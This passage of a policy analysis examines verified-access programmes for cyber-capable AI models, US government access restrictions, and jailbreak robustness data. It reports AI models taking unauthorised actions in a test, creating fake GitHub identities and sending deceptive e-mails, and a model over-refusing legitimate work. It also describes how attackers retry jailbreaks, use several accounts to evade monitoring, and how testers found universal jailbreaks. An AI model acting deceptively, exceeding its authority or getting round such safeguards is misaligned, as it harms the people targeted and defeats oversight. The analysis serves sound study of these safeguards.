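- a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw
- a recognised testing accreditation

A smaller firm that has none of these must have been registered as a business for at least a year. It also needs two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a client reference or similar document from the past 12 months.

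An outsider can check most of these criteria, so they are more objective than "defensive impact". Anthropic nevertheless warns that meeting them "doesn't guarantee approval". Objective criteria can also favour established organisations. A company's own red team must show, for example, a security certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. A skilled team at a young company may have none of these. OpenAI is right that published criteria limit arbitrary decisions by individual reviewers, but whoever writes the criteria still decides which kinds of defender can easily meet them.

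### What applicants report

A few users have published accounts of the process. They are individual experiences and can't show how often Anthropic or OpenAI approves people.

A red-team practitioner complained in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) about running into Anthropic's new restrictions in April after asking the company's coding tool to help identify interesting patterns. AI agents speed up this sort of research considerably for red teams.

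Van de Meer, an independent researcher who reports flaws to the owners of affected systems, was blocked several times while tracing a fault in the FreeBSD operating system, though he was not planning an attack. To get verified access, he confirmed his identity with an official document, filled in a form about his work and pointed Anthropic to his blog and public profiles. He advises applicants to offer evidence that anyone can check. Approval belongs to an account's organisation, not to a person, so access through his private account would not carry over to an employer's. He still thought the restriction was right, and wrote that he would have been more worried if it did not exist.

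Fintable, a small company, published the approval e-mail it received from Anthropic on 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Under the approval, Anthropic would no longer block Fintable's basic penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty work by default. The approval covered one Anthropic account organisation, and a team that uses several has to apply for each. Liu wrote in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that he had enrolled in OpenAI's programme and then applied to Anthropic's, which he found similar.

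None of the four describes a rejected application. Someone with a public blog also has the kind of evidence van de Meer recommends. An equally capable researcher who works anonymously, or whose contracts forbid publication, has less of this evidence to show.

### Do AI companies pick winners?

In June, Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models, which AI companies control. Axios also pointed out that selective access is good business for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they can keep dangerous capabilities from the public and still sell them. Both companies were considering a stock market listing at the time.

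The lobbying shows that firms valued access and thought they might influence who got it, but not that they succeeded. Anthropic selected Glasswing partners by invitation, so an organisation outside the programme had few alternatives to asking for access.

Some security firms now use approval as a selling point. In announcements from May listed by the software security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), IRONSCALES called itself the first email security vendor that Anthropic had verified, and MIND made a similar claim for data security. Mondoo, another vendor, told prospective customers that its approval was "an independent read on how a company actually operates". That overstates what Anthropic checked. By Mondoo's own description, Anthropic looks at who is applying, what they build and how they plan to use the access. A customer learns that Anthropic considers the vendor a legitimate defender,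 but learns little about whether its product works. Anthropic is also not a disinterested judge, because it sells its models to the companies it approves.

Access has become much easier to get, which is the best reply to the criticism. By September thousands of people were using Daybreak. Since October any security team or independent researcher with a paid account has been able to apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Lobbying matters less when people can apply through a form. Two companies offer similar programmes, so neither alone decides who gets a capable model.

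The criticism is more convincing for the upper tiers. Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, and firms approved early can do work that their competitors are still waiting to do. Glasswing members, which Anthropic chose in the spring, also have an advantage over later applicants. They moved to Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models, whereas a new applicant has to prove that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain why Red Team Access is not enough. Operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an applicant.

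### Who may sell services built on the models

For many security firms, using a model internally is worth much less than selling products or services that use it. Anthropic's approval for internal use covers independent bug bounty research but not client work, and Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for selling without permission. Since October, Anthropic has widened the range of offerings it will consider.

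| Type of offering | Who instructs the model | Position in October 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The firm's own staff, who review the results before the client sees them | Open to applications | Open, with a target of about a week |
| Constrained product | Nobody outside the firm, and customers never see raw output | Closed, though firms could register interest | Open for defensive products that retain data |
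| Unconstrained product | The customer, or the customer sees the model's answers directly | Closed, though firms could register interest | Closed |

These rules favour firms that sell people's time over firms that sell software. A consultancy can have 20 testers work with Claude and sell their reports. A software company cannot yet get approval to sell the same test as an automated product, because Anthropic has opened constrained products only for Defense Access and counts penetration testing as Red Team work.

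Escape, a small security company, welcomed its place in Anthropic's programme and described building offensive security tools as "the whole platform". It presented the access as a way to do research, which approval for internal use covers. Under the current rules, that approval does not cover selling the results inside an automated attack tool. One way round this is for customers to get verified themselves, since Anthropic lets approved users bring Defense Access and Red Team Access to other companies' platforms that support the programme. The vendor's sales then depend on its customers passing a check as well.

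Anthropic also competes with some of the firms whose applications it reviews. When its own scanner, Claude Security, moved to Mythos 5 in August, Anthropic was already helping selected partners build the model into their tools. Other vendors could not apply to sell even a constrained product until after the October launch. This sequence gave Anthropic and its partners several weeks in the market without those rivals, though Anthropic may have had sound safety reasons for starting with its own product, which it could monitor closely.

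OpenAI also sells through partners. On its Daybreak page, it offers them the chance to "build differentiated security offerings" with its models. In September it announced more than 35 partner products and services. Cisco and Okta, a company that manages logins, are among the partners, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Competitors can't easily copy a product that sets a security vendor apart, so OpenAI's choice of partners can affect the market even if every vendor may apply.

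### Paying for access

Both companies have tried to reach defenders who could not otherwise afford the models.

| Date in 2026 | Programme | Amount | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | $100 million in credits | Glasswing partners and other participants in the Mythos preview |
| June | Anthropic's programme for governments | $15 million in credits | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments |
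| August | Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help secure open-source software |
| September | OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | Utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers |

Anthropic's early spending appears to have favoured organisations it had selected. It charged Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, and offered credits to cover their use. If the roughly 200 organisations that had joined by June shared the credits equally, each would get about $500,000. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop. At that maximum, $15 million would cover 150 of them.

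Governments' credits also bought less capable models. SC Media reported that governments could spend them on Opus 4.8, Claude Security and Claude Code. In June the credits gave them a model already on public sale, while Glasswing partners were using Mythos. The gap narrowed in August, when Claude Security switched to Mythos 5, but only for organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. By October Anthropic had given models and technical support to more than half of US states, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026).

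OpenAI's programme is much larger, at $1 billion, given as credit for its own products. The company wants recipients to use the credit within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Providing the service may cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion, and the programme introduces thousands of potential customers to its tools. The announcement does not set out what recipients will pay once the credit runs out, so a water utility that reorganised its security work around Daybreak could face a bill it had not budgeted for.

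OpenAI's programme also includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies. The pilot combines access with guided training and practical help. After recent attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical assistance. By OpenAI's own account, teams found and tested fixes while the water systems kept running. Outside engineers were available to help, so this does not show what a utility could do with access alone.

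### Defenders without security staff

Credits do not make up for the staff shortages that Ee and Kraprayoon described at hospitals and utilities. War on the Rocks added that most water utilities and hospital networks cannot afford the patching systems that would let them act quickly on what Mythos found.

In April, OpenAI planned to reach such organisations partly through programmes supported by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That month, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had sharply cut the agency's funding and staff and proposed further cuts. Its nominee to run CISA had been waiting more than a year for a Senate decision. OpenAI's plan therefore relied partly on public support that was shrinking. Training programmes and commercial suppliers can replace some of that support, but a supplier has less reason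 to serve a rural utility that can pay very little.

Anthropic's latest attempt also works through suppliers. On 8 October it launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, engineers and threat research to companies that already protect power grids, water systems and transport. Its 11 founding partners include CrowdStrike, Deloitte, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Anthropic is starting with a small group of these suppliers, which already know their customers' equipment.

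The equipment is a large part of the difficulty because industrial controllers may run for decades and operators often can't switch them off to install a patch, so known flaws can stay open for years. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, found it unclear how the partners would test and install fixes without interrupting service. Anthropic also had not specified who would pay for the computing. Operators gain little from finding more flaws if they can't patch them, although they can still isolate the vulnerable equipment or monitor it more closely.

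Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* similarly reports that experts welcomed faster discovery but considered repair the bottleneck. Glasswing could also create a large store of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*.

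Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have the same difficulty with repairs. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on the same day as the infrastructure programme, scans their projects for free. Its reports explain each flaw, how an attacker could exploit it and how to fix it. Nobody at Anthropic reviews the reports first, so some may be wrong. Constantin reported that Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000. Maintainers who sign up get results from Anthropic's strongest models without passing the checks for verified access, but they have to find time to sort real flaws from false alarms.

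## What do governments decide about access?

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided who could use their cyber-capable models, though both worked with government testers. That month, the US government ordered a review process for new models, caused Anthropic to switch off two models and asked OpenAI to limit a third to a short list of customers. The government has since lifted those restrictions, but it kept the legal power it used for the harshest one and now helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest level of access.

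| Date in 2026 | What the US government did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Ordered agencies to design a voluntary review of advanced models | None at first |
| 12 June | Required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Anthropic switched both off for everyone |
| 26 June | Exempted a list of organisations from the Mythos 5 licence, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol | More than 100 US organisations were to regain Mythos 5, and about 20 customers got Sol |
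| 30 June | Withdrew the licence requirement | Fable 5 returned to the public the next day |
| August | Agreed a review framework with the largest developers | Up to 30 days of government testing before release |
| October | Took part in Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access | Officials have a say in who may test critical systems |

### The order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the executive order that started the process. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". The test is classified. The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a framework that would let developers do three things:

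- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners who get the model early

A developer could decline all three. The order contains no penalty for declining, and under one clause it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

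Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the developer is ready to give the model to selected partners, which is before public release. Some news reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), described the period as a review before public release. A company that followed the framework would show its model to the government, then to chosen defenders and then to the public. Anthropic had followed much the same sequence with Mythos, but under the framework officials would help choose the defenders.

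President Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it would weaken America's lead in technology. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews before choosing voluntary ones, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The signed order also set a shorter review period than an earlier draft, according to The Washington Times (2026). Companies had worried that a longer period would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

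### The directive against Anthropic

Ten days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers, including Americans.

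The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters to chip exporters about particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreign national, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

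It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the model stays on Anthropic's servers, and only access to what it can do crosses a border. The government seems to have relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Reddie considers it debatable whether existing law covers access to a model.

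Four House members, two from each party, questioned Lutnick about this in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They understood that he had relied on a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. They asked what evidence supported applying that rule, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

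### The security case and the reply to it

Commerce did not publish the letter or its evidence, and officials gave only some of their reasons. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters described a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

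In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He also said this kind of letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

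The security argument has some merit. Only Anthropic's safeguards kept Fable 5's public users from accessing Mythos 5's capabilities. Officials who learn of a flaw in those safeguards can't immediately know how large it is, and they have little time to find out when the model is already on sale.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that this hole was small. The company's later tests supported that view, since less capable models found the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was judging its own product, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes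 him telling reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action.

Even if the hole had been serious, a nationality rule was a poor way to close it. The directive did not bar an American criminal from using the same jailbreak, but it took away a tool that foreign defenders were using to repair their software. American defenders lost the tool too because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. According to GovConWire, those defenders included parts of the NSA.

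Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this action did not meet that standard. It also warned that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same rule applied to everyone.

Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. No public evidence settles the question, but the government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests officials were worried about more than one company.

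### The approved customers of 26 June

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government asked for the limited release and that OpenAI "shared" the partners' participation with officials. O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, reported that only customers approved by the administration had access, about 20 at that point. Quartz (2026) called the arrangement a "government-curated access list". The accounts differ on whether officials could remove a customer from the list or were only told who was on it.

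In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wide release while the administration worked out a repeatable process. The preview of Sol was narrower than Project Glasswing, although OpenAI had argued in April against that kind of selective access.

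OpenAI rated Sol below Critical because the model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. However, it also gave the uncertainty of such tests as a reason for a phased release. Without the government's request, OpenAI might still have run a short preview, though probably with more participants.

The request also went further than the 2 June order. OpenAI could not have volunteered for the framework, which did not yet exist. Refusing would have been risky because Commerce had just forced a competitor's models offline and OpenAI's chief executive had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days earlier. Kessler made the pressure explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

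Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it could give Mythos 5 to some users again. Lutnick's new letter removed the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions were to benefit. Commerce allowed the release of Mythos 5, which has no cyber safeguards, first and kept its restrictions on Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards. That order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted classifiers, which is also the reasoning behind verified access.

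### The terms of the return

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, takes its title from this unsettled outcome.

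Anthropic also promised to:

- give designated officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks
- share reports on attackers before publishing them
- set aside computing power for government tests

These promises carry more weight than ordinary corporate pledges because Commerce can reimpose the licence. Neither Congress nor the public helped write them. During the June restrictions, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, with no law or oversight.

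Before OpenAI released Sol widely in July, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

On 4 August the White House presented its finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it largely from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026) collected their accounts in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

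The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither term clearly. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close to the final product as possible. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and even the developer's employees may have limited use of it. The list of trusted partners who get early access is also secret, so a security firm that is not on it cannot find out why.

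Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The liberal Center for American Progress also called it de facto licensing, voluntary "in name only". Their description fits the events of June better than it fits the text of the order, because the pressure on developers comes from the export-control power that Commerce has already used once.

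Secrecy has some justification, since a published threshold would reveal to a hostile government what American officials consider dangerous and might help a developer stay just below it. This is a better reason to classify the tests than to withhold the rules on who reviews a model, how long they may take and how a company can challenge the result. In early September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* on a lawsuit against federal agencies over the framework and on criticism from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

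### What the government still decides

By late 2026 the US government influences access in three ways. First, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, though the agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Second, under the June order, officials can help a participating developer choose its early partners. Third, the Commerce Department can still send another letter.

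The US government is most directly involved in verified access through Anthropic's Specialized Access, the tier for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews every new applicant in depth "in collaboration with the US government". The company has not explained what officials check, whether they can veto an applicant or how an applicant could appeal.

Government involvement is easiest to defend at this level. Officials may know of an applicant's links to a hostile intelligence service, and they can judge what an attack on a bank-transfer system would do to the country. But an organisation could lose access because of secret information it cannot correct, or because it has fallen out with the administration. The June order expressly creates no rights that a rejected applicant could enforce in court.

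### What the US and UK institutes test

Before some releases, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measure what a model can do and attack its safeguards to see whether they can make the public version do the same. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, AISI and private testers took part in thousands of hours of such attacks, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden help. Neither institute issues licences, so a developer can in principle release a model that they have criticised.

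CAISI's opinion became more important during the dispute over Fable 5. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and found both extraordinarily strong. When asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler also pointed to CAISI. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards may still leave a risk that officials refuse to accept. However, the government has not published the assessment that would show how it weighed the safeguards against the remaining risk.

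The tests can cause harm. In July, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important cyber classifiers. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive e-mails. AISI is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

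### Allies, the EU and excluded countries

The effects of the American decisions on other governments are much better documented than those governments' official replies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown created uncertainty among allies and "stunted" their cyber capabilities. Allied organisations waited longer than American ones because the first approvals covered only the United States. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over Glasswing's international members. In October it was still working with the government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access, in the United States and abroad. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access therefore needs a review involving a foreign government.

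*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British think tank RUSI, argued that decisions about who may use these models were moving quietly out of open politics and into national security, and that governments were trying to regain some control over standards that AI companies had set case by case. The UK has more influence than most because its institute tests models itself. But that influence may depend on Washington. Conner lists as an open question whether the August framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

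Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American threshold for deciding which AI deserves scrutiny with the EU AI Act's public criteria for sorting AI by risk. Those criteria determine a developer's obligations but do not give European defenders a right to use an American model.

Chinese models are the obvious alternative for countries that American companies exclude. War on the Rocks argued that every unpredictable pause in American access pushes developers and governments towards Chinese suppliers, whose models are cheaper and nearly as capable. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that Washington has not settled how it will treat Chinese models sold in the United States that are equally dangerous but have weaker safeguards.

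### Does any law require verified access?

No American law in force appears to require developers to verify their users before helping them with cyber work. The government came closest with the letter of 26 June, which limited Mythos 5 to named organisations, and that limit lasted four days.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June | In force | Nothing compulsory |
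| August framework | Agreed but unpublished | Voluntary submission of covered models for up to 30 days |
| Export-control letters | Withdrawn for Anthropic, but Commerce can send more | A licence before foreign nationals use a named model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

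The details of the two state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws let developers choose their own safeguards, which can include verified access. A company that includes verified access in a published framework might find it harder to drop that safeguard quietly.

The law has changed less for attackers. The June order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal statutes.

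Congress could replace this mixture. Trahan sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight of advanced models to a civilian-led federal framework, because she thinks the public should be able to see and question that oversight. Pillsbury (2026) described a separate bipartisan draft from June that would create a federal system and temporarily override some state AI laws. Depending on which laws it covered, such a bill could suspend the published safety frameworks before the federal government had published its own rules.

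## Can restrictions and identity checks keep the capability from attackers?

No American law sets a standard for default restrictions or identity checks, so their strength depends on the developers. Attackers who want a model's full cyber skills can open an ordinary account and try to get past the default restrictions, or get hold of a verified account, for which the developer has already lifted many of those restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed results on jailbreaks, but much less on how often verification fails.

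### What a 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI's best-known figure for Astra's default restrictions is a 91.5% refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built the set by telling attacker models, AI systems that write jailbreaks, to get past earlier GPT models. It then sent the same prompts to every model and counted the refusals. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra could not have scored well just by recognising familiar attacks.

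| Model | Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9% to 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9% to 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4% to 94.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4% to 83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8% to 90.5% |

Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. But the attacker models wrote the prompts to beat older models, so the comparison favors newer ones. Cybersecurity was also Astra's weakest subject in these tests, whereas Astra refused more than 97% of the prompts about biology.

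A model can also score well by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-6 models, refused more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warned that some of Luna's high scores might reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how much legitimate work the model completes.

### Ten attempts instead of one

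The 91.5% refusal rate is for one attempt per prompt, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the prompts, so *p* is 0.085, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 0.59.

| Independent attempts | At least one success against GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success against GPT-6 Astra |
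|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 25 | More than 99.9% | 89% |

On these assumptions, an attacker has at least an even chance of getting a jailbreak prompt past Sol by the second attempt and past Astra by the eighth. Given the confidence interval for Astra's refusal rate, the chance of success within ten attempts is between 44% and 71%. To keep that chance below 1%, a model would have to refuse about 99.9% of jailbreak prompts.

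Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be lower or higher. Astra may nearly always refuse some requests and nearly always answer others. In the extreme case, 8.5% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, so an attacker who repeats one request ten times still has only an 8.5% chance of success. But attackers can also change their approach after a refusal or borrow a technique that worked for somebody else, which may make the tenth attempt much more likely to succeed than the first.

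OpenAI also tested its models against AI attackers that could converse with them and adjust to their answers. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones in its training. OpenAI noted that the test is particularly hard to pass when the attacker has many attempts.

One successful attempt is rarely enough for a serious attack. Suppose an intrusion needs 20 pieces of help that the model should refuse. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, each piece takes about 12 attempts on average, and the whole intrusion takes about 235. Most of those attempts end in refusals, and each refusal gives the developer another chance to notice the account. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because once the attacker has found it, each step takes roughly one attempt.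 OpenAI made universal jailbreaks the focus of private testing for GPT-5.6.

### What the other layers add

OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone. In ordinary use, classifiers also check the conversation and can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. If they hypothetically caught nine in ten harmful answers, the chance of success would fall from 8.5% to 0.85% per attempt, and from about 59% to about 8% for at least one success in ten independent attempts.

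The gain is that large only if the model and the classifiers fail on different requests. A prompt that misleads the model may also mislead a classifier that reads the same conversation. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce such shared failures, but it does not describe doing this for cybersecurity. OpenAI's classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity may help, since they do not rely on the prompt's wording alone.

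OpenAI also tested the whole system by attacking it. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development, and it added protections against them. One part of this search took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The testers could see the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which are hidden from customers, so an outside attacker would probably need more effort to find the same weaknesses.

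OpenAI can make repeated attempts harder by further restricting or closing accounts that its monitoring flags, so an attacker may never get to make 235 attempts. Attackers can respond by using several accounts. OpenAI lists this as a threat, along with users who combine harmless-looking steps across sessions, products and tools. Its monitoring uses more context for high-risk users, but that helps only after OpenAI has identified them as high-risk.

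### What outside testers found

| Model | Testers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | A universal cyber jailbreak after six hours |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | Participants in a bug bounty | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

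AISI's results are the most worrying. According to The Decoder, AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had specified, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and trying again after OpenAI strengthened the system. It found universal jailbreaks every time. Some enabled long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive skill. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

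AISI's researchers had information that criminals lack. They could read OpenAI's exact policies and the reasoning of the model that judges conversations, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Their result shows how quickly well-informed experts can break the safeguards. Someone who sees only a refusal would probably need longer, though a well-funded state group could spend the extra time.

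Anthropic's outside testers found Fable 5 harder to break. Claims Journal reported that participants in the company's external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find, but it does not show that they are extremely rare. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is statistically compatible with a rate of about one every 330 hours. At that rate, ten people working full time would need less than a week on average to find one. The wider testing by governments and private firms also found none in thousands of hours, which makes so high a rate less likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

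These results do not establish that Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6, because the testers may have had different access and skill. Anthropic also blocks more legitimate work, which leaves an attacker fewer openings. OpenAI gave the four private organisations that tested Astra detailed feedback on what each layer had blocked, so their failure to find a serious jailbreak is stronger evidence than a similar failure by ordinary users would be. But OpenAI counted only jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden help and kept enough of the model's skill, so a narrower or less effective bypass might not have qualified.

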